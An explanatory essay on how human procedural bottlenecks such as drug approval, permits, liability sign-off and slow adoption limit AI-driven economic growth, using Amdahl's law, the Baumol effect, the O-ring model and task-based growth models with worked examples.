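# Human procedural bottlenecks as a limit on AI-driven economic growth and takeoff speed

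## What is a human procedural bottleneck, and what kind of speed might it limit?

A human procedural bottleneck is a step that stays slow because law, custom, liability or trust requires a person's decision, a waiting period or a human presence. The step need not be technically hard. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (February 2025), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, imagines that AI multiplies the rate of good drug ideas by ten. He argues that until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changes how it works, the constraint is the rate of drug approval rather than discovery. Ten times as many candidates would queue for about the same number of approvals, so patients would see few more new medicines than before.

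The drug example is part of a longer argument, mostly about people and organisations that are slow to adopt new tools. Government and the sectors it subsidises make up a big part of the American economy, and Cowen expects them to use AI late or badly. Their share of the economy may grow as AI makes other things cheaper, because activities whose productivity rises slowly tend to take a rising share of spending (the Baumol effect). In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Tyler Cowen*, he estimated that government, health care, education and non-profit bodies together make up half of the economy, and guessed that replacing the slow adopters would take about 30 years. Half is probably too high, because it counts some organisations twice. A non-profit hospital belongs to both health care and the non-profit sector, and a state school to both education and government.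 But even if the true share is a third, slow adoption would affect a large part of the economy.

Inside firms, Cowen points to slow adopters and to employees who hate AI. He also uses the O-ring model, in which a team's worst performer determines what the whole team achieves. Once AI does its part of a job extremely well, the human colleague is the worst performer, and most further improvement in the AI is wasted. He supports this by noting that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. That evidence seems weak, since it compares people within the ordinary human range. Cowen anticipates this objection and relies on the O-ring model to answer it.

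Cowen also draws on history. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and he expects AI to spread faster than that, but more slowly than its developers think. American growth has stayed near 2% a year through enormous changes in technology. He admits he cannot explain this, but takes it as a warning against any forecast far from 2%. Market prices in early 2025 did not point to a rapid transformation either. He guessed that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, though he called this "very much a guess".

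Cowen makes this argument even though he trusts AI experts on what the models will be able to do. He relies on people who study the spread of technologies to judge how soon everyone else will use them. He has kept to the argument as the models have improved. "Human bottlenecks" are again the explanation in the description of a keynote he gave in New York in May 2026, which the blogger Bill Benzon reposted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

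Patel argued that AI workers could be as conscientious as they are clever, and could write the best report the FDA had ever seen. Cowen agreed that they could be conscientious, but said that a drug that might have taken 20 years would then take ten, and would still have to go through clinical trials and regulation. Patel also raised China, where growth ran at about 10% a year for decades, and Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around $200 per person. This is a fair point, because a poor country can copy techniques that already exist elsewhere. But China had permits, committees and reluctant officials too, so procedures as such do not rule out 10% growth, at least for a country that is catching up.

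### Five kinds of procedure

In a passage from *The Economist* that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, Cowen lists energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and "institutional sluggishness" as obstacles. Only some of these are procedures. The procedures differ in what would speed them up, and they fall into roughly five kinds.

- Legal permission. Builders know how to put up homes, as the political scientist Mounk remarked in a conversation with the economist Luis Garicano. What holds construction back is regulatory approval, zoning law and worry about how a neighbourhood will change.
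- Waiting for evidence. A clinical trial has to follow patients for long enough that a drug's benefits and harms can show themselves, however quickly a computer designed the molecule. Part of that wait is biology. The procedural part is the rule that nobody may sell the drug until the evidence is in.
- Sign-off by someone liable. A structural engineer puts a professional seal on the drawings for a bridge and answers for them if the bridge fails. Software can check the same calculations in a second, but it has no licence to lose and no assets for a court to seize.
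- Deliberation within organisations. A developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for code reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with teammates, as the economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*
- Steps where people want a person. A concert audience pays to watch a string quartet play music that it could hear at home from a recording. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, count such "relational goods" among the things that could keep growth down even while AI's abilities explode.

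Many cases combine several kinds of procedural bottleneck. A new drug needs a clinical trial, the regulator's approval, a hospital committee's decision to stock it and a doctor's signature on the prescription.

A shortage of chips, electricity or building materials is a physical bottleneck rather than a procedural one, because it would remain even if every regulator and committee disappeared. Such a shortage can limit growth strongly. In researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI's effect on growth, described in the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of thinking labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay as they are. Tasks that machines cannot yet do are also distinct from procedural bottlenecks. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The Robotics Bottleneck*, finds it plausible that humanoid robots are in the very early days of deployment. If a job is slow because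 no robot can do it yet, the limit is technical rather than procedural.

As a rough test, a bottleneck is procedural if the step would still be slow with a perfectly capable machine that had all the power and parts it needed. The test is harder to apply when shortages and procedural delays overlap. A data centre may wait years for its grid connection because transformers are scarce, because the permit is late, or both. If both are causing the delay, removing one may save very little time.

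### Growth, productivity and two kinds of takeoff

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The official US definition, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, is the value of the final goods and services produced within the country. A drug adds to GDP when patients buy it. While the drug waits for approval, it adds little more than its developer's spending on it.

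An economy can produce more by using more workers and machines, or by getting more out of those it has. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output divided by labour and capital combined, measures how much it gets out of them. Economists write this as Q = A × f(K, L), where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, f describes how the two combine, and A is TFP. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 2026), the output of American private business rose 2.6% in 2025 and its combined inputs rose 1.7%, so TFP rose 0.8% after rounding. The bureau's handbook lists technology as one source of such gains, along with efficiency improvements, economies of scale, the movement of resources to better uses, and better management. So a country could raise its TFP without inventing anything, for example by halving the time its builders spend waiting for permits.

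US GDP per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones attributes 1.3 percentage points of the growth since the 1950s to total factor productivity, 0.5 to rising education and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work (*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, 2023). Electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors all spread during those 150 years, but growth did not speed up. Jones suggests that growth may have stayed at 2% precisely because a new technology of that size arrived every few decades.

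Explosive growth would break with all of this. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines it as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent pace. World output grows at around 3% a year, a little faster than American income per person, because it includes population growth and faster growth in poorer countries that are catching up. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth, but would double in under three years at 30%. In some models, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a finite date, which Davidson lists among the objections to them.

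Much lower growth rates would still be remarkable. Moll and Imas point out that over 15 years, a country growing 4.7% a year becomes twice as rich, and one growing 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich. They suggest first asking how rich a country will be at some date and then calculating the growth rate from that, because people who start with the rate tend to name figures whose consequences they would not believe.

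Writers on AI use "takeoff" for a rapid rise, which is confusing when they don't say what is rising. Capability takeoff is the speed at which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Economic takeoff is the speed at which AI raises measured output and its growth rate. Davidson makes nearly the same distinction, between "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff", and offers ways to measure each. His measure for capabilities starts below human level. It is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The median in the simulations in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) is about three years. The model ignores delays between developing an AI system and putting it to work, so procedures can have almost no effect in it.

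One of Davidson's measures of economic takeoff is the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In such a takeoff, people would live through several years of very unusual growth before the fastest growth began.

Capability takeoff and economic takeoff can happen at different speeds. Davidson describes a case in which AI improves rapidly while regulation and safety concerns keep it out of the economy, and those barriers give way only over many decades. He also describes the reverse, in which each generation of AI takes less time to adopt than the last, so the economic effects arrive more abruptly than the capabilities behind them. Ordinary economic growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is advancing slowly.

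Procedural bottlenecks most directly affect economic takeoff. They slow capability takeoff only to the extent that AI research must also go through human procedures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress.

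### Three claims about the limit

The claim that procedures limit growth can mean at least three things, and telling them apart requires distinguishing the level of output from its growth rate. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, includes a forecast with both kinds of effect. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that their work is about 60% of the economy, which gives 18% more output after ten years. This is a level effect, a one-time gain that then stops adding to growth. The forecast also includes a growth effect, an extra percentage point of growth each year for as long as the effect lasts.

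The mildest claim is that procedures temporarily hold down the level of output. If the 18% takes 25 years to arrive instead of ten, people lose a good deal in the meantime, but the economy eventually reaches the same level. The economist Gad Levanon takes a similar view in *Economic Outlook*, arguing that American GDP may now be well below what AI already makes possible, and that the gap may widen before it narrows. Growth would be faster than normal while the economy caught up.

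A stronger claim is that slow procedures lower the growth rate for as long as they stay in place. Suppose AI could deliver growth of 5% a year, but slow procedures hold it to 3%. After 30 years the economy is 2.4 times its starting size instead of 4.3 times, and the gap keeps widening. Better AI still helps, but less than it would if the procedures sped up too.

The strongest claim is that procedures permanently cap growth. Output then could not grow faster for long than the slow steps expand, and past some point better AI would add nothing. For this to hold, a procedure has to be essential, nobody can find a way to expand or bypass it, and people have to keep it however much income it costs them. Cowen makes a weaker claim. He describes drug approval as the constraint only until the FDA "gets its act together", and he expects the long-run results of AI to be amazing. Jones (2026), in *A.I.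 and Our Economic Future*, also describes a delay. He thinks automating intelligence may well speed up growth, but the large gains have to wait until machines take over the vast majority of "weak links", the essential tasks whose low output limits the total.

A legislature can change a rule quickly, so it is harder to argue that a procedure will limit growth permanently than that a shortage of land will. But someone has to want the change. When Patel asked what the specific bottlenecks were, Cowen referred to the audience and said, "Humans. Here they are." He expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes the world that people prepared their children for, and he declined to predict who would win.

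## How much can one slow step hold back a fast process?

The basic arithmetic comes from computing. Amdahl (1967) doubted that wiring many processors together would make computers much faster. About 40% of the instructions that computers ran were for managing data, and these seemed to have to run in sequence, so extra processors could not share them. Amdahl thought that designers might cut these instructions by half, but almost certainly not by two-thirds. Even if everything else took no time, the whole job would then run at most five to seven times faster. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

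His paper has no equations, but the formula that now bears his name is short:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). *Parallel Performance Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Systems*, gives a ceiling of ten times if 90% of the work can speed up and 100 times if 99% can. For smaller shares, the ceiling is low and easy to get close to. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang's (2026) essay on chip design, engineers make a fifth of the work 20 times faster. The whole project then runs 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would only have raised that to 1.25.

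In a stylised example, a drug needs four years of discovery, seven of clinical trials and one of regulatory review. Discovery takes a third of the time, which is about right according to the Bearably Light blog post *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, which gives that figure for all the work before human trials. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, so faster discovery alone can speed up the whole process by at most 1.5 times. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total to 8.4 years, while halving the length of the trials, with no help from AI in discovery, would cut it to 8.5.

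The ceiling also depends on the slow steps staying slow. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that trials of better-designed drugs might take one year. If so, our drug would arrive after two years, six times faster than before, and the review's share of the total time would rise from a twelfth to half. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. Amdahl was fairly hopeful about bottlenecks in general, noting that engineers had overcome one after another, although it was always hard to foresee how.

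The formula assumes that each step waits for the previous one to finish, but Wang points out that the stages of real projects overlap. A regulator who reads trial data as they come in could eliminate most of the final year without reading any faster.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made the more fundamental objection that people with a more powerful computer usually take on a bigger problem. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories used a machine with 1,024 processors to run three physics programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs. The team got more than 1,000 because they enlarged the problems to suit the machine, and sequential work such as loading the program did not grow with them.

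In medicine, the equivalent would be using AI to find ten times as many drugs, rather than one drug sooner. But every new drug needs its own trial and review, whereas a computer loads a program only once, however big the problem is. So Gustafson's reply helps only if many more trials and reviews can run at the same time.

### Delay and capacity

How much a slow step can hold back a fast process depends on the step's capacity, which is how many cases it can handle in a year. Delay is how long one case takes. Suppose a regulator needs a year for each application and can handle 50 a year. If companies submit 50 a year, each gets its decision after a year. If AI raises the number of applications to 500 a year, the regulator still decides 50, and the other 450 join a queue. After ten years, 4,500 applications are waiting, and the newest will wait 90 years if the regulator takes them in order.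 A regulator with the same one-year delay but no limit on capacity would decide all 500 each year, each one a year after it was submitted.

Cowen's example of ten times as many drug ideas and the same number of approvals is therefore a claim about capacity. *Uneven Frontiers*, a post by the drug developer Formation Bio, has figures that seem to fit this claim. The FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, about as many as usual, although the number of drugs in development had doubled. But approvals would also stay flat if the extra candidates failed in trials or were still waiting to enter them, so the figures don't show that the FDA was at capacity. Santoro (2026) argues that the search for molecules was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

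A regulator that can complete only 50 full reviews could still do more good with 500 applications than with 50 if it could pick out the best ones, but picking also takes effort. If a first look takes a twentieth of the effort of a full review, 500 first looks take as much effort as 25 full reviews, so the regulator can complete only 25 more. Wang describes the same danger in chip design, where AI can generate more variants than engineers and testing tools can inspect. The number of accepted changes then falls as the number of candidates rises.

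A fixed delay without a capacity limit does much less damage to growth. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) sets out the simplest model of such a delay, in which the technology in use today is the best that existed w years ago. If the best existing technology, called the frontier, grows at a steady rate g, technology in use grows at the same rate but stays at e^(−gw) of the frontier's level. With an eight-year lag, technology in use is at 85% of the frontier if the frontier grows 2% a year, and at 20% if it grows 20% a year. Removing the lag would raise the level of technology in use by 17% in the first case and almost fivefold in the second.

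Nelson and Phelps were writing about education, which they thought helped managers and farmers adopt new techniques sooner. They found their first model unsatisfactory because people should adopt a technique faster when it is more profitable. That criticism applies less to a waiting period set by law, which lasts just as long for a very profitable product. In their second model, people put a fixed fraction of the gap between frontier and practice into use each year. The table compares the two models, assuming continuous growth. The fraction in the second model is set to one eighth, so that its average lag is eight years, as in the first.

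| Growth of the frontier per year | Technology in use, fixed eight-year lag | Technology in use, an eighth of the gap closed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% of the frontier | 86% |
| 5% | 67% | 71% |
| 10% | 45% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 9% | 29% |

At high growth rates, gradual adoption does less harm than a rule that nobody may use a new technique until year eight, because some people start using each technique immediately.

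The percentages describe an economy that has been growing steadily for a long time. If the frontier suddenly sped up from 2% to 20% growth a year, the fixed lag would keep technology in use growing at 2% for another eight years before it sped up too. By then the frontier would be five times its starting level.

The rule that a delay does not change the growth rate has an important exception. Both models assume that the frontier advances whether or not anything gets through the procedure, which is only partly true in medicine. Bearably Light notes that a shortage of data, especially from human trials, limits the accuracy of the models that companies use to discover drugs. If each generation of drugs has to wait for results from the last, the delay slows growth itself. Suppose each generation is twice as good as the one before. A twelve-year cycle then gives growth of 5.8% a year. Instant discovery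 shortens the cycle to eight years and raises growth to 8.7%, after which only faster trials or reviews can raise it further.

### When one task can spoil the rest

A slow step delays a process, but a badly done step can also destroy the value of the steps done well. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models this effect. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Each task has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after a worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a flaw that always reduces its value by 5%. Kremer multiplies the qualities, so with capital held fixed, output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. He also assumes that firms cannot replace quality with quantity,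 so two mediocre chefs cannot substitute for one good one.

Suppose a product needs ten tasks, nine done at a quality of 0.9 and one at 0.5, and output is found by multiplying the ten qualities. Output is then 19% of the maximum. If AI does the nine tasks perfectly, output rises to 50% and can rise further only if the tenth task improves. Raising that task's quality from 0.5 to 0.6 now adds ten percentage points to output, compared with about four before AI. Jones therefore expects weak links to earn high returns. He uses this to explain why radiologists, who do more than read scans, are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

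In the O-ring model, a 10% improvement in any task raises output by 10%, whether the task is the best or the worst performed. Cowen and *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* (Silicon Continent) both take the model to mean that the worst performer decides the result, which is only roughly true. The worst performer does decide it when the others have no room left to improve, which is the situation Cowen had in mind.

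Kremer calculates that halving the quality of two tasks across a whole economy, such as accounting and machine maintenance, would cut output by 75%. The reward for doing any of the other tasks better would also fall by 75%, so people would invest less in those skills, and output would fall further. A bad approval process could discourage investment in drug discovery in the same way. Normally the high returns to a scarce skill attract more people to it, but Kremer doubts that markets will fix bottlenecks in public goods such as policing or electricity. Permits and drug approvals seem to have the same problem, since companies cannot set up a competing regulator when approvals are slow.

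When tasks happen in sequence, late mistakes do the most damage because they ruin the work already done. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure but painted the face and hands himself. Final trials and approvals also come late, after most of the money has been spent.

Long chains of work can also fail often even when each step is reliable. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chain succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Liang concludes that people will have to keep checking AI's work at regular intervals, so human effort will stay proportional to the size of the task. That proportionality holds for any fixed error rate, but the intervals can become very long when the rate is low. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to check every 22 steps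 if the steps are 99% reliable, and every 223 if they are 99.9% reliable.

Silicon Continent applies the O-ring idea to European rules that require human oversight, and argues that these rules make a process as slow as the slowest person in it. Not all of its examples support this. European rules keep two pilots in the cockpit, which costs airlines money but does not make the aircraft fly more slowly. The rules for algorithmic trading require people who can monitor the programs and shut them down but, as described, do not require anyone to approve each trade. Oversight limits speed much more when every case has to wait for a person than when a person only has to be ready to step in.

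### What people do with the time they save

In Kremer's model, a worker's quality at a task is fixed. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) lets it depend on how much time the worker spends on the task. The worker has a fixed number of hours, so when machines take over some tasks, the rest get more time, and a weak link can improve without being automated. Suppose someone has 40 hours for ten tasks, spends four hours on each, and does each with a quality of 0.7. Machines then take over eight tasks, which leaves 20 hours for each of the other two, and their quality rises to 0.9. Together those two tasks used to preserve 49% of the product's value and now preserve 81%, which raises output by 65% on top of whatever the machines add.

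This makes a human bottleneck look less rigid than Amdahl's formula suggests, and it means labour income can rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other, common indices of job "exposure" to AI, which add up the risks task by task, will overstate how many workers lose out.

They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together or not at all, even if the machines improve smoothly. Two other papers reach similar results for different reasons. In *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group then adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) looks at the order of the steps and finds that AI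 can take over a whole chain of neighbouring steps at once. If these models are right, small gains from early automation are a poor guide to the gains from later automation.

### What more staff can and cannot speed up

The extra hours help most where cases are waiting for someone to look at them. A reviewer who no longer has to check tables by hand can read more applications, or read them better. Hiring also helps, and in the queue example ten times as many reviewers could handle all 500 applications. The Bain brief *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that more than half of clinical trial sites lack capacity, so understaffing may also explain part of the slowness of trials. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a laboratory where AI summarises the papers but people still move fluids between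 test tubes and wait for an ethics board to approve the work. The laboratory could hire more technicians, and the board could meet more often.

Extra staff usually raise capacity more easily than they shorten delay. Liang cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that adding people to a late project increases the communication burden with the square of their number. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 20 people form 190. Twenty reviewers with separate files hardly need to talk, so they can decide about twenty times as many cases as one reviewer, but they would not finish a single shared file in a twentieth of the time.

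Waiting for trial results and getting regulatory approval are quite different delays, although Liang groups them together as ones that AI cannot shorten however clever it is. Much of an approval consists of reading and judging, which more people or better tools can speed up. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years, however many doctors work on it. Enrolling more patients can sometimes shorten a trial. If a trial has to run until 300 patients have had a heart attack, and 2% of patients have one each year, it takes about a year and a half with 10,000 patients and about nine months with 20,000. But the larger trial would still miss a side effect that takes three years to appear. Adding officials also doesn't shorten waiting periods set by law, such as 60 days for public comment.

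Suppose that three of the seven years of trials in the stylised case are spent finding sites, recruiting patients and processing data, and the other four following the patients. If discovery were instant and there were enough staff to make recruitment, paperwork and review almost instant, the drug would arrive after about four years. That is three times as fast as the original twelve years, and twice the gain from instant discovery alone. Getting below four years would require the regulator to accept evidence from before the end of the follow-up.

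## Why do task-based growth models say that slow tasks restrain growth?

When one step in developing a drug is slow, its share of the total time limits how much time faster discovery can save. In a whole economy, the equivalent is the share of spending that goes to slow activities, which rises as the fast activities become cheaper.

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why slow tasks restrain growth, first with William Bowen in a study of the finances of the performing arts, and then in a more general model of 1967. Four musicians take about as long to play a Beethoven quartet as they did in 1800, while a factory worker with modern machines produces many times more. Factories can therefore pay much higher wages, and ensembles have to raise theirs too or lose their players to other work. This makes concerts more expensive relative to factory goods. If people want concerts almost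 as much as before, they spend a larger share of their income on them. This is the Baumol effect. In the 1967 model, productivity grows steadily in one sector and not at all in the other. If the economy keeps producing the two goods in the same proportions, more and more workers have to move to the stagnant sector, and growth in output per worker falls towards zero.

Suppose AI raises productivity by 20% a year in one half of the economy, while in the other half it rises by 0.5%. Growth in the whole economy is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending:

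0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 10.25%

Once the slow sector takes 90% of spending, growth is much lower, although productivity in each sector is rising as fast as before:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 2.45%

By then, if better AI doubled the fast sector's growth to 40% a year, total growth would rise by only two percentage points.

How quickly spending shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. If the fast sector's product becomes 10% cheaper relative to the slow sector's, a σ of 0.3 means that people buy about 3% more of it relative to the slow sector's product. This doesn't offset the lower price, so the fast sector's share of spending falls. If σ were exactly one, the extra purchases would offset the lower price and growth would stay at 10.25%. If σ were above one, spending would move towards the fast sector and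 growth would rise towards 20%.

If prices follow costs and both sectors pay the same wages, the slow sector's share rises from 50% to 90% in about 18 years when σ is 0.3, and in about 41 years when σ is 0.7. The Baumol effect slows growth but doesn't reverse earlier gains. In the first case, the economy is still two and a half times its original size after the 18 years.

### From sectors to tasks

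Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter that first circulated in 2017. They treat AI as the latest stage of at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. They ask why that automation left growth, and the share of income going to owners of capital, roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Automating a new task raises capital's share of income, but machines then make the task cheap and its share of spending falls, so the two effects can roughly cancel. They conclude that growth may depend less on the tasks an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve.

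Their model assumes that machines never get better at a task they already do, and it takes the pace of automation as given. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) drops both assumptions and fits the resulting model to American data. Its numbers have changed between drafts. The March 2026 draft sets out the whole calculation and warns that the numbers may change again. Jones and Tonetti issued the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026.

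The model combines the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Each α is the weight of a task, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity, such as better quality or a worse use of resources. When σ is below one, the inner exponent is negative, so a task with very low output adds a very large term to the sum, which lowers the total, while a task with infinite output adds nothing to the sum. With two equally weighted tasks and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). If both outputs are 1, the total is 1. Raising the first to 100 brings the total to 1.98, and raising it to infinity brings it only to 2.

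Within a task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the task is the same. A machine can completely replace the person who tills, but however much soil is tilled, the crop still has to be harvested.

Automation is the moment when a task switches from labour to capital. Firms switch when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so at that moment the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. With an advantage of 3.6 percentage points a year, which is the March draft's estimate for American private business, the machine is more than 40% ahead after ten years. This gives a simple equation for growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

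TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × the machines' advantage

Baseline growth is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from Z. For American private business since 1950, it is −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year.

The Baumol effect works through capital's share of income. If machines improve on a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap, capital's share falls, and the second term shrinks. For example, computers' share of private business income fell from about 4.3% around the end of the 1990s to about 3.0% now, although firms use far more computing power. Jones notes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times more transistors than they had in the 1970s, but that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

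### What infinitely productive machines would add

The same model gives an upper limit on what AI can add by improving only some tasks. Call the share of total costs that goes to those tasks s, and let their output rise k times while everything else stays as it was. Then

(new output / old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = s × k^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)

As k goes to infinity, the first term on the right vanishes because its exponent is negative. Solving for output gives

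new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's ceiling with s as a share of costs instead of time. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all the work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they put at half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain in output from infinitely productive software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
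|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% (3.4 times the old output) |
| 0.9 | 20% | over 3,700% (38 times the old output) |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in a third of the economy would raise total output by less than a fifth. The result for cognitive work depends heavily on σ, while the result for software hardly does unless σ is close to one.

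The 19% also depends on the assumption that the lawyers, programmers and accountants whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards, because the formula leaves everything else unchanged. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same equation, with σ still at 0.3, would give a gain of 48%. If firms also invested until capital had grown as much as output, the economy would end up about 2.7 times its old size.

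That is too optimistic, since an accountant will not quickly become as good an electrician as someone who trained as one. But it means the formula describes the immediate effect better than the long-run one. How close the economy gets to the higher figures depends partly on whether people can enter the slow occupations at all. Licensing requirements and caps on training places would keep it closer to 19%.

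### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the model to work out how much automation contributed to American growth, which first requires measuring how fast machines took over tasks. By their measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

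Labour productivity, as the model defines it, rose by 2.3% a year. But automation raises this figure even if workers don't improve, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, which is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4% a year. Subtracting it leaves −0.1%, so people's own improvement and all other sources together contributed roughly nothing, and the growth must have come from machines improving faster than people.

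This is less odd than it sounds, because the official statistics already exclude the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti question whether today's graduates are much better than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. The subtraction does, however, require that the tasks firms automated used at least as much labour as the average human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines.

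They then imagine that the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual rate on those tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. TFP rose by a factor of about 2.4 over those 73 years. Without the 87%, it would have risen by about 12%.

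The loss is smaller for single industries, partly because Jones and Tonetti freeze most of them in 1987 rather than 1950, which gives the loss less time to build up. It is at least 57% of TFP growth in car making, half in both retail and software, and 20% in computers. Agriculture, which they freeze in 1950, loses at least 28%.

The share of growth due to automation depends a good deal on how we define it. It is zero if we count only the moment when a task switches from people to machines, much as Apple and Google contributed very little to growth in the year they were founded. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, put the share at around half.

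If the accounting is right, rules that reserve work for people could greatly reduce output. Past growth needed both better machines and a steady supply of new tasks for them to do. A law that bars machines from some tasks is a partial version of the 1950 freeze, and the lost output grows every year because machines keep improving at the work they are barred from doing.

### Three long-run cases and two simulations

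Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. In the first of three cases that Jones and Tonetti consider, people always have to do some of them. Output per person then eventually grows only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

That severely limits the growth rate, but income could rise a long way before the limit takes hold. In their simulation of this case, people permanently keep 3% of tasks, compared with the 19% they did in 2023. The model's equations imply that income per person rises almost 18-fold as all workers move into that 3% and machines make everything else abundant, leaving aside any change in people's own productivity or in Z.

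In the second case, machines take over every task by some date. Output then depends only on capital, which the economy can produce more of, and growth explodes. In the third case, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth may or may not explode.

To put dates on these cases, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas that make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. New ideas become harder to find as the stock of them grows, which works against this feedback.

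In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The three long-run cases look the same for about 75 years, so in this simulation, whether the last tasks are ever automated makes no difference to anyone working today.

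The other simulation assumes that the whole economy follows the record of the computer industry, where machines gained 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the equations omit something, such as land or energy, but it does mean that slow tasks have stopped restraining growth.

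Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect an outcome in between. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% growth over the next 10 to 15 years also falls between the two simulations.

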